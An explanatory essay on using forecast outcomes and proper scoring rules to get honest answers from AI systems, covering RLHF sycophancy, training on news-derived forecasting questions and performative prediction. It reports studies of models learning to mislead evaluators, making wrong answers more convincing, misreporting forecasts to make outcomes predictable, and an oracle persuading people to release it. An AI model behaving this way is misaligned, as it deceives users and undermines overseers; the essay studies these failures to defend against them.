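# Using forecasts to get honest answers from AI on questions people cannot check

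## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now answer many questions that the people asking cannot check. People cannot check a forecast when a model makes it either, but almost anyone can once the outcome is known. Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore proposed that developers ask AI systems large numbers of forecasting questions, wait for the outcomes, and learn which systems and ways of reasoning give honest and well-judged probabilities. People would then rely on those systems and methods for questions that no outcome will ever settle.

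Questions differ in whether and when people can check the answers, as three examples from medicine show. "Will this Alzheimer's drug succeed in a trial that reports next year?" has a resolution, a moment when people learn the outcome and record it under rules fixed in advance. Research may settle "What causes Alzheimer's disease?" slowly, over decades, and perhaps never on any particular day. "How should a health service weigh a cure for one patient against prevention for another?" never resolves, because no event would count as its outcome. A chatbot will answer all three in the same fluent tone, so the tone doesn't help a reader tell a good answer from a bad one.

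### Why approval rewards answers that look right

Most developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the chat model until its answers earn high predicted scores. The truth of an answer affects this training only through the judgement of the people picking. When they can check an answer, as with a short sum, they mostly pick the true one. On the trial question, they can judge only whether an answer sounds informed, so they will probably prefer a confident paragraph about how the drug works to a bare "20%". Lukas Finnveden notes in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that it is easier to measure whether an answer persuades people than whether it persuades them of the truth.

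Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, is one well-studied way that winning approval can differ from telling the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it through two stages. First, the reward model learns from biased comparisons that agreement is good. Then, if agreeable answers are over-represented among the answers with high scores, harder optimisation makes the chat model more sycophantic. The bias in human comparisons looks smaller than many people assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public collections of human preferences. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right. For invalid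 claims about moral or personal matters, it ranged from +23.4 points in one collection to −2.3 in another. It is therefore too broad to say that training on approval teaches flattery, and much depends on whom developers ask and how. But wrong answers can also please raters for other reasons, and these figures don't measure how often raters miss errors unrelated to flattery.

On that point, people usually cite the experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF raised the share of the model's outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. In one of the story set-ups, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

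Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found serious faults. The reward model was never given the story, and the chat model was given so little of it that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to settle the answer. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and moved to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the human study, and they still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

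A narrower lesson still holds, which is that training on approval seems to work about as well as the judge's access to the facts allows. When the judge and the model could both see the story, this training improved the answers. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll put the omissions back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. This lesson bears more directly on forecasts because, on the day somebody asks the trial question, no judge has the facts needed to check the answer.

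In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the general problem of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval for these tasks, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Using another AI as the judge does not remove the difficulty, because a model trained against an AI judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such training.

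Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is generalisation, which means training on tasks that people can supervise and hoping that good performance extends to the rest. The other is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot evaluate unaided, typically with help from AI systems themselves. For example, two systems may argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or a system may break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Such help can fail without anyone noticing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the output of an AI system that they knew to be right most of the time but not always. In one of its studies, some participants researched the claims online unaided, while others also had structured guidance from the same AI system. The paper concluded that giving such judges meaningful help is not trivial. To test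 whether any kind of help works, an experimenter needs questions whose answers somebody knows or will eventually learn.

### Honest, true and calibrated answers

An answer is honest if it reports what the system believes, meaning the estimate its own processing supports, and true if it matches the world. A system that has learned a mistaken theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease, and repeats it faithfully when asked, gives an honest but false answer. A system is calibrated if, across many answers, its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true.

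A calibrated system can still be dishonest. Suppose that 100 Alzheimer's drugs go to trial and 10 succeed. A system privately gives 20 of them a 40% chance of success and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. These ratings match the results, with 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 succeeding. In public, however, the system reports 10% for every drug. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the drugs succeeded, but they conceal what it believes and are useless to anyone choosing between the drugs. *OpenForecaster*, an account of training models to forecast, explains that under a proper scoring rule a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true confidence. Such a rule would give the flat reports a worse score than the private ratings. But an outsider sees only the score the system earned and cannot directly see the better one it could have had.

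*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* distinguishes honesty from "truth-seeking", a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. A system might honestly report a view about the trial question that it took straight from a press release. Scoring a system on outcomes somewhat discourages both concealing beliefs and failing to examine them, because each reduces accuracy.

An AI system can still answer the weighing question honestly, by reporting the view it holds. Philosophers disagree about whether the question has a true answer. The system's calibration on it cannot be measured, because no outcome ever shows whether an answer was right.

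### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for the proposal runs as follows.

1. People cannot readily check a forecast when an AI system makes it.
2. Almost anyone can check it after the event.
3. By comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, people can therefore identify the methods of reasoning, and the habits of particular systems, that yield honest forecasts.
4. Those methods and habits carry over to questions that have no outcome.

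If all four hold, people have some reason to trust the same systems and methods on the cause and weighing questions.

Forecasts are hard to check beforehand almost by definition. A reviewer can catch bad arithmetic or a neglected statistic in a forecast about the drug, but cannot look up the result. Forecasts are usually easy to check afterwards, provided that someone set the rules for resolution in advance and the question was specific enough to settle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking questions, waiting until they resolve, and then scoring the answers, but adds that this is impractical for evaluating models quickly. Researchers therefore often ask a model about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from it. This creates problems with leakage, which is when a model has access to information from after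 the date on which it is supposed to be forecasting.

It is partly a bet that judging forecasts by their outcomes will lead to honest methods. A single outcome shows almost nothing about whether a probability was right. If a drug succeeds, a forecast of 30% might still have been correct. Even if 100 independent events each had a 70% chance of happening, the number that happened would vary by chance, falling between about 61 and 79 in 95% of cases. Many outcomes are also not independent. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes and speaks about advanced AI, said in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there is only one history, and that a model that learns from the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment and health in that period. Data on a million individual workers would provide far more independent outcomes, but on a narrower kind of question.

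Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, an earlier essay on AI and society's ability to find the truth, argues that if AI systems consistently get the right answers to questions they have never seen, this indicates that they are reporting honestly and without much bias. That seems right for those questions, since a system that shaded its answers would usually lose accuracy. But grading against outcomes rewards honesty only if the grading is well designed. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that human forecasters already face bad incentives. One large platform, Good Judgment Open, used a scoring rule that was not proper. Tournaments on another, Metaculus, gave people a reason to misreport their probabilities, because only the top few places earned money.

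Most of the proposal's value depends on the premise that what works on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones. That premise is an empirical bet, and it is more plausible for some questions than for others. The cause question draws on much of the same evidence as the trial question. If a drug removes a suspected cause and patients do not improve, that is evidence against the suspicion, and a system with good judgement about trials has probably learned to weigh such results. The weighing question has less in common with either. Careful arithmetic and applying the same standard to arguments on both sides would still help, but trial results do not show how much a prevented illness matters compared with a cured one. Finnveden says only that he is optimistic that it could help to find strategies that work where there is ground truth and apply them where there is none. Shulman is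 more confident, and proposes testing explicit rules of reasoning on questions with knowable answers before extending them to abstract ones.

### A test, a training signal and a track record

Discussions of the proposal often run together three uses of outcomes that grade different things.

An experimenter can test an oversight method by picking questions whose outcomes the overseer does not know, letting the overseer reach a probability with an AI system's help, and later grading that probability against the outcome. Suppose one panel of doctors hears two AI systems debate the trial question and 200 others like it, while a second panel reads a single system's advice. If the first panel's probabilities score better, that is evidence for debate, regardless of what anyone thinks of the particular model. The Forethought essay also recommends a hostile version, in which a red team (a group playing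 the adversary) makes the AI advisers as subtly misleading as it can. If people then make terrible forecasts, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about the more distant future. These experiments are hard to run on past events because people, unlike a model with a known training date, cannot be kept from learning the news. Finnveden therefore concludes that the experiments may have to start soon.

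Developers can also use outcomes to train the model itself, by scoring its probabilities after questions resolve and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that such training consistently improved accuracy and calibration on both synthetic and Metaculus questions. The method is attractive for alignment because the reward comes from outcomes and does not depend on persuading a human judge. The 2026 post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* argues that without outcomes, developers can teach a model to give the current expert consensus or the answer that users will like, but have no signal for what is "actually true".

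Finally, comparing a system's forecasts with outcomes builds a track record that can give people reason to trust it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a public benchmark for AI forecasters, treats a record that outsiders can verify as a condition for trusting, licensing or selling such a system. Shulman worries that if a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and the advice suits OpenAI, people will have little reason to believe it. A record of accurate forecasts on contested subjects, open to inspection by rival parties, would partly address this worry. Finnveden adds a reason to begin early, which is that people may agree to give weight to a method before they know which side of their disputes it will favour, but refuse once they know.

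Keeping the uses apart matters because evidence that one works is weak evidence that another does. A debate format that helps doctors judge drug trials might help them with the weighing question even if no model's trained habits carried over. A track record, by contrast, is evidence about a particular system, and retraining that system makes the record partly out of date. Training can also make a record harder to interpret. Once developers have rewarded a model for thousands of accurate forecasts, another accurate forecast is likely whether the model aims for accuracy in general or only to score well on whatever it expects people to grade. In the terms of Bowkis and colleagues, the test serves scalable oversight, while the training signal relies on generalisation.

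### Origins, and Finnveden's case for forecasting data

The testing use is the oldest of the three in the alignment literature. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), by Ought, a research group that was building a forecasting tool called Elicit, described automated forecasting as "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Ought used "judgmental forecasting" to mean forecasting that relies on human judgement because the data for a statistical model do not exist. It saw the slow arrival of outcomes mainly as an obstacle, because reinforcement learning needs fast feedback. It therefore expected that beating human forecasters would require an unproven method of oversight, such as debate.

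Shulman's interview and Finnveden's two essays gave outcomes a larger role. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of the ideas in both essays, so the interview and the essays are not independent endorsements. Finnveden adds an argument for producing forecasting data in bulk. Some AI systems would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and others would read the paper and record what happened. He favours this partly because of the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that use ever more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. A developer with more computing power can generate more questions, so the approach should not go out of date as models improve. His main doubt in 2024 was whether current models were good enough to make it easy.

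Finnveden thinks that what models could learn from such data depends on how far ahead the questions look. Questions about the next day are so plentiful that models can learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words. Questions about events one to twelve months away provide too little data for that, but enough to compare strategies. Developers could instruct different systems to reason in different ways, verify that they do so, and see which forecasts are best. Beyond about a year, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to fall back on human feedback. They could use the one-to-twelve-month questions as a "lab" for finding out which kinds of argument, and which kinds of exchange between people and AI systems, that feedback should reward. He wants the lessons in a form that people can understand. A person could apply "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" to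 the cause question with some idea of whether it fits, but couldn't do the same with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to improve the scores.

Finnveden does not think forecasting data would be enough without scalable oversight. He points out that an AI system trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world while its developers saw only projected prices. Similarly, a system could give excellent probabilities for many Alzheimer's trials, but its answers might never include what it had learned about the cause of the disease.

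## Why does scoring against outcomes reward honest probabilities?

Weather forecasters faced badly designed grading long before AI developers did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters who ended up "hedging" or "playing the system" because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than analysing the weather. He proposed a way of scoring probabilities that gives forecasters no reason to do this.

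### Two scores and a short proof

Take the question of whether an Alzheimer's drug will succeed in its trial. Let x be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecaster privately puts the chance of success at p and publicly reports r. The Brier score for this question is

(r − x)²

and lower is better. A report of 70% scores 0.09 if the drug succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. (Brier's original formula added the same quantity for the "no" side of the question, so the 1950 figures are twice the modern ones.)

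The forecaster does not know x in advance, and can only choose r to get the best score on average, given the belief p. That average is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Reporting p is therefore best, and moving the report away from p by d adds d² to the expected penalty.

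The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who reports a probability r of success scores ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. If the forecaster believes the probability of success is p, their expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope with respect to r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)). The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is highest at r = p.

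*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Both of these scores are strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking scores are improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by misreporting their belief. One example is absolute error, the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p, the expected error is p + r(1 − 2p). This is linear in r, so reporting either 0 or 1 minimizes it. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. Training a model on this score would teach it to round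 every probability to 0 or 1. Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome creates the same incentive, because on a yes-or-no question that probability equals one minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but improper.

Suppose that higher scores are better, and plot the score that an honest forecaster expects against the probability that the forecaster believes. Under each of the infinitely many proper rules, this curve is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle. Each possible report r corresponds to a straight line touching the curve at r, and the height of that line at p is the score expected by someone who believes p but reports r. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so misreporting never raises the expected score. Convexity also means that extra information about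 the event always improves the expected score or leaves it unchanged, as MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?*, so a proper rule rewards forecasters for learning more as well as for reporting honestly.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, this mistake worsens the Brier score by 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much as saying 60% when the true chance is 70%. It worsens the logarithmic score about two-thirds as much as that second mistake does. Someone who wants honest forecasts of unlikely disasters should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, though a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. AI developers are also more familiar with the logarithmic score, since its negative is the loss they use to train language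 models to predict text.

### What a good score is made of

An average Brier score combines how hard the questions were, how well the forecaster distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, and how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, separates these by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same questions. The first is the original forecasts. For the second, an analyst recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it, so if drugs rated 60% likely to succeed did so 40% of the time, every 60% becomes 40%. The third uses the base rate, the overall share of events that happened, as the forecast for every question.

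The score of the base-rate set measures base uncertainty. If the base rate is f, it equals f(1 − f). The improvement from the base-rate set to the recalibrated set measures discrimination, the forecaster's ability to separate likelier events from less likely ones. Whatever the issued forecasts lose against their recalibrated versions is miscalibration. Then

Brier score = base uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

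Meteorologists usually call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.

The earlier example of 100 Alzheimer's drugs, in which 8 of the 20 promising drugs and 2 of the other 80 succeeded, shows how each part works.

| Forecasts | Base uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every drug | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
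| 40% for the 20, 2.5% for the 80 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 60% for the 20, 0% for the 80 | 0.09 | 0.0085 | 0.0225 | 0.076 |
| 50% for every drug | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish one drug from another. The overconfident forecaster in the third row is miscalibrated but has a better score and is more useful, because they rank the drugs correctly. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI system knows, since the system could have learned only the base rate.

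Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot add discrimination. An analyst with enough past results could turn the third row into the second by relabelling 60% as 40% and 0% as 2.5%. But no relabelling of a constant 10% would reveal which drugs were promising. If a system has that information but reports the base rate for every drug, a proper rule penalizes it by 0.0225 per drug, which gives it an incentive to share the information.

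Brier's own data look similar. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 in modern units, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

The split works less well on the mixed question sets that people use to test AI systems. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate of "the first listed answer" across elections, share prices and epidemics is not meaningful in the way a base rate of rainy days is. Changing which answer is listed first changes the calibration and discrimination figures even when the forecasts stay the same. They suggest averaging over the different ways of grouping the answers. The results also depend somewhat on how the analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%. The overall Brier score has neither problem, which is a reason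 to treat it as the main result and use the parts for diagnosis.

### How many questions it takes

The proof is about average scores, but actual scores also depend heavily on luck. Suppose that every question in a long series has a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of 0.1², or 0.01, per question. On any one question, the first forecaster scores better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it does not. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times the average gap that an experimenter wants to detect.

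Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is about 320. The better forecaster still has only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold at that point, because the observed gap will fall below its expected value about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 660 questions. Using the logarithmic score doesn't help, since it raises the 320 to about 340.

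Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, because the gap grows with the square of the error while the noise grows only in proportion to it. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,300 questions by the first standard, while telling 70% from 90% takes about 80. Scoring against outcomes can therefore expose a badly overconfident system with fairly few questions, but it is poorly suited to choosing between two good systems or noticing that a system has shaded its answers by a few points.

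These figures also assume that both forecasters answered the same questions, so that much of the luck cancels out. If each answered a separate set, the experimenter would need five times as many questions in each set, about 1,600, even with every question at exactly 70%. Real sets also differ in difficulty. *Evaluating probability forecasts*, a statistics paper from 2012, shows that the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same events estimates the true difference in their accuracy, even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities. The paper uses this method to compare official weather forecasts for Queens, New York, made one to seven days ahead.

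Some subjects provide too few outcomes to score forecasters on. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to establish which forecasters are good at predicting them. AI systems have one advantage over human pundits, because a developer can test the same model on thousands of questions about other subjects in an afternoon. However, the mathematics of scoring does not establish whether a model's record on other subjects is evidence about its election forecasts.

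### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof assumed that the forecaster could not affect the term p(1 − p). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stated that nobody involved could influence the predicted event. But published forecasts often influence the events they predict, and researchers call such forecasts performative. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that probabilistic election forecasts made people more certain of the result and reduced turnout.

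Suppose a small company needs to raise money to finish its Alzheimer's trial, and investors read an AI system's forecast of whether it will raise the money. If the system publishes a probability p, the company's chance of raising the money becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0% frightens investors and leaves a 20% chance, while a forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50%.

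But a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. If the system publishes 0%, the company raises the money one time in five, so the average score is 0.20. If it publishes 100%, the company fails one time in five, and the average is again 0.20. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points, yet both score better than the accurate one. The expected score for any forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, so the accurate forecast gets the worst score of any the system could publish.

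The system gains by making the outcome more predictable. Moving the chance from 50% to 20% cuts the unavoidable part of the score from 0.25 to 0.16, and misreporting by 20 points adds back only 0.04. The logarithmic score weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Under that score, the system's best reports in this example are about 16.5% and 83.5%, each roughly 13 points from the chance it brings about.

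Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the example is typical. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which exactly one fixed point exists and some other report scores better. This holds even when the chance of the outcome moves less than the forecast does, as in the example, where a 10-point change in the forecast moves the chance by only 6 points. They also prove that if the relationship between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random in a reasonably general way, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of absolute certainty.

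The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the paper's bound limits the error to half the strength of that influence. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the outcome's true probability by 6 points, the forecast could be wrong by at most 30 points. If it moves the probability by only 1 point, the maximum error is 5 points. In the paper's simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it exceeded 0.138. These were toy models, and most real forecasts probably have less influence, though forecasts from an AI system that millions of people consult might be an exception.

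For questions with two outcomes, a different proper rule could in principle fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report comes as close to a fixed point as anyone likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. A small misreport near 67% might be penalized exponentially more than the same misreport near 50%, so a model trained on such a rule might be much worse at judging even chances. They prove that every rule achieving this kind of accuracy has the same defect. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves it.

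Accuracy is not the only concern when a forecast can change the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate once readers had reacted. Even a system limited to accurate forecasts would score better with 10% or 90% than with 60%. The Brier score would rate 10% and 90% equally, although depositors would prefer the 10% chance of a run.

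A different way of training may avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that adjust the forecast while holding the outcome's probabilities fixed, then let the world react before adjusting again. In the investor example, if a system started with a forecast of 80%, the money would be raised 68% of the time, so the forecast would move to 68%. The money would then be raised about 61% of the time, and the forecast would move there, eventually settling at 50%. Because each adjustment treats the probabilities as fixed, the system never searches for forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Whether a real training run behaves like this depends on its details. A method that tries many reports and reinforces whichever scored best could find the extreme forecasts instead. A model trained only on events that are already over cannot influence them, so the problem does not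 arise during that training.

When people act on a forecast, sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid-19 case in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen, so every possible number is wrong. They propose conditional forecasts instead: an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. These remain true after they are published.

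Conditional forecasts can also reward dishonesty when people act on them. Suppose a health service will fund whichever of two drugs has the better forecast. A system thinks the first has a 50% chance of working if funded and the second a 5% chance. If it reports those probabilities, the service funds the first drug and the system expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it instead reports 0% for the first, the service funds the second, the system expects a better score of 0.0475, and nobody ever tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in such settings, even when the conditional forecasts cannot affect the probabilities they describe. One repair they study ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the person deciding, which requires the designer to know what that person wants. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary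 Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scoring rules that relies on audits instead.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

A more direct remedy is to reward a system only for forecasts that could not have influenced anything. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Each answer has a small chance of "erasure", which means that no human ever sees it. An automatic process instead stores the answer and scores it with a proper rule once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle receives a reward of zero, whatever the outcome.

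The oracle is rewarded only for erased answers, so it does best by answering as if its answer will be erased. In that case nobody reads the answer, so it cannot affect the outcome, and the original proof applies again. Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about a danger worse than distorted forecasts, that a very capable system might write answers designed to persuade people to release it from its restrictions. Their design removes that incentive too, because the system is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, and those cannot persuade anyone. The design assumes that the system cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

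The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can differ from what happens once people do. Suppose the company in the earlier example would have a 35% chance of raising its money if no forecast appeared. The oracle forecasts 35%, investors read this, and by the earlier formula the chance rises to 41%. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts, which partly fulfilled themselves, persisted however long it trained. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 after the oracle published a forecast of 6.

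A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want self-negating prophecies, which prompt people to prevent the harm they predict. A health ministry, for example, needs to know that there will probably be an outbreak if nobody reads the forecast. But a person deciding whether to invest in a company needs a forecast that accounts for people reading it.

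Other drawbacks are more practical. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, collecting the 320 scored forecasts from the earlier calculation means asking 32,000 questions. Each erasure also leaves a question unanswered, perhaps an urgent one, and people cannot get around this by asking a second oracle. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its forecast would describe a world shaped by the second oracle's answer. People must also still find out the outcome when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people will test the treatment even after an erasure. If a hospital tests only what the oracle recommends, erased forecasts about treatments can never be scored.

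So the design suits questions whose outcomes will become known anyway and on which people can accept sometimes getting no answer. Most questions in a forecasting tournament meet both conditions, but many of the decisions for which people would most like an AI system's advice do not.

### What the proof covers

Even when the forecast has no influence, the proof covers only the outcome that somebody will record. Suppose a system gives an Alzheimer's drug a 60% chance of meeting the trial's official measure, a change on a brain scan, but only a 30% chance of helping patients remember more. If the question resolves on the scan, the system gets its best expected score by reporting 60%. That is an honest answer to the question as written, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as a view about patients. The score doesn't depend on the 30% or on the explanation that comes with the forecast, so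 a system could attach an invented account of the drug's chemistry to an honest 60% without lowering its score.

The forecaster also has to care about the expected score, but rewards often depend on something else. MacKay, who runs football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York, warns that a reward that is not proportional to a proper score is generally not proper. The proof no longer applies if forecasters get a bonus for passing a threshold, or if prizes go to the top places, as on Metaculus. Near the end of such a tournament, players just behind the leader do better by giving more extreme probabilities than they believe. The leader has the opposite incentive, and with a few games left in the department's first tournament, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities to protect a lead. Requiring every forecast in advance would have prevented this.

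Even a sensible adjustment to a score can weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities. To compare results from easy and hard questions, forecasters often report skill scores, which divide the improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting, though for the Brier version the gain from doing so shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. A developer can avoid the problem by training on the original score and using the skill score only in reports.

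Another difficulty with AI systems, raised earlier, is that good scores do not show what a model is optimizing for. The proof shows which report gives a forecaster the best expected score on the current question. It cannot show that a particular model is optimizing for that score, or what the model will do when its answers will not be scored.

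## How is a language model trained on events that have not yet happened?

Developers usually use events that have already happened, but after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has seen no training data. They ask the model to forecast the result, which they can look up, and score the forecast within seconds. Some researchers instead use events that have not happened yet and wait for the results. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 questions a day on such events, stores a model's forecasts, and works out the rewards as the events resolve. Three open models improved over successive days of this training. But waiting is slow, and most of the evidence comes from training on the recent past.

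### From a news archive to a training question

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* describes in detail how Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first worked out which events the model could not know about. Its makers had published no knowledge cutoff, and the model gave inconsistent answers when asked for one, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Its knowledge could not extend past its release in April 2025, so they tested it only on events from May to August 2025. Their training questions, however, cover events from January 2024 onwards, so the model may already have known some of the answers.

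The researchers collected 248,321 articles from five news outlets and had a second model write three questions about each. Every question came with background, rules for resolving it, and a short answer copied from the article. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A third model then rejected questions that the article did not clearly settle or that were not about the future, and kept the best one from each article. More than 40% of the questions it kept contained the answer in their text, although the second model had been instructed to avoid this. The third model rewrote or rejected most of these. After further cuts, 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions remained, about 7%.

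When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Its forecasts improved when it was trained on 30,000 questions that didn't give away the answer, and improved more when it was trained on only 10,000 that had passed every filter.

Even a carefully edited question can reveal part of the answer if its writer has seen that answer. For example, "Who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July?" implies that parliament will confirm somebody by then. *Future-as-Label* describes a way to reduce this risk. The developers freeze a news archive at a chosen date, and a model writes yes-or-no questions using only the articles published before then. A separate model, the resolver, reads later articles to find out what happened, without access to the forecasts.

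The forecasting model also needs recent news. Chandak and colleagues gave it up to five short passages from their archive, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date. In their tests of several models, such passages raised accuracy by 9–18%. They avoided live search engines because websites update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model run its own searches during training. They tried to block later information with a list of banned sites, a check on publication dates, and another model's judgement of each search result.

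### One update, worked through

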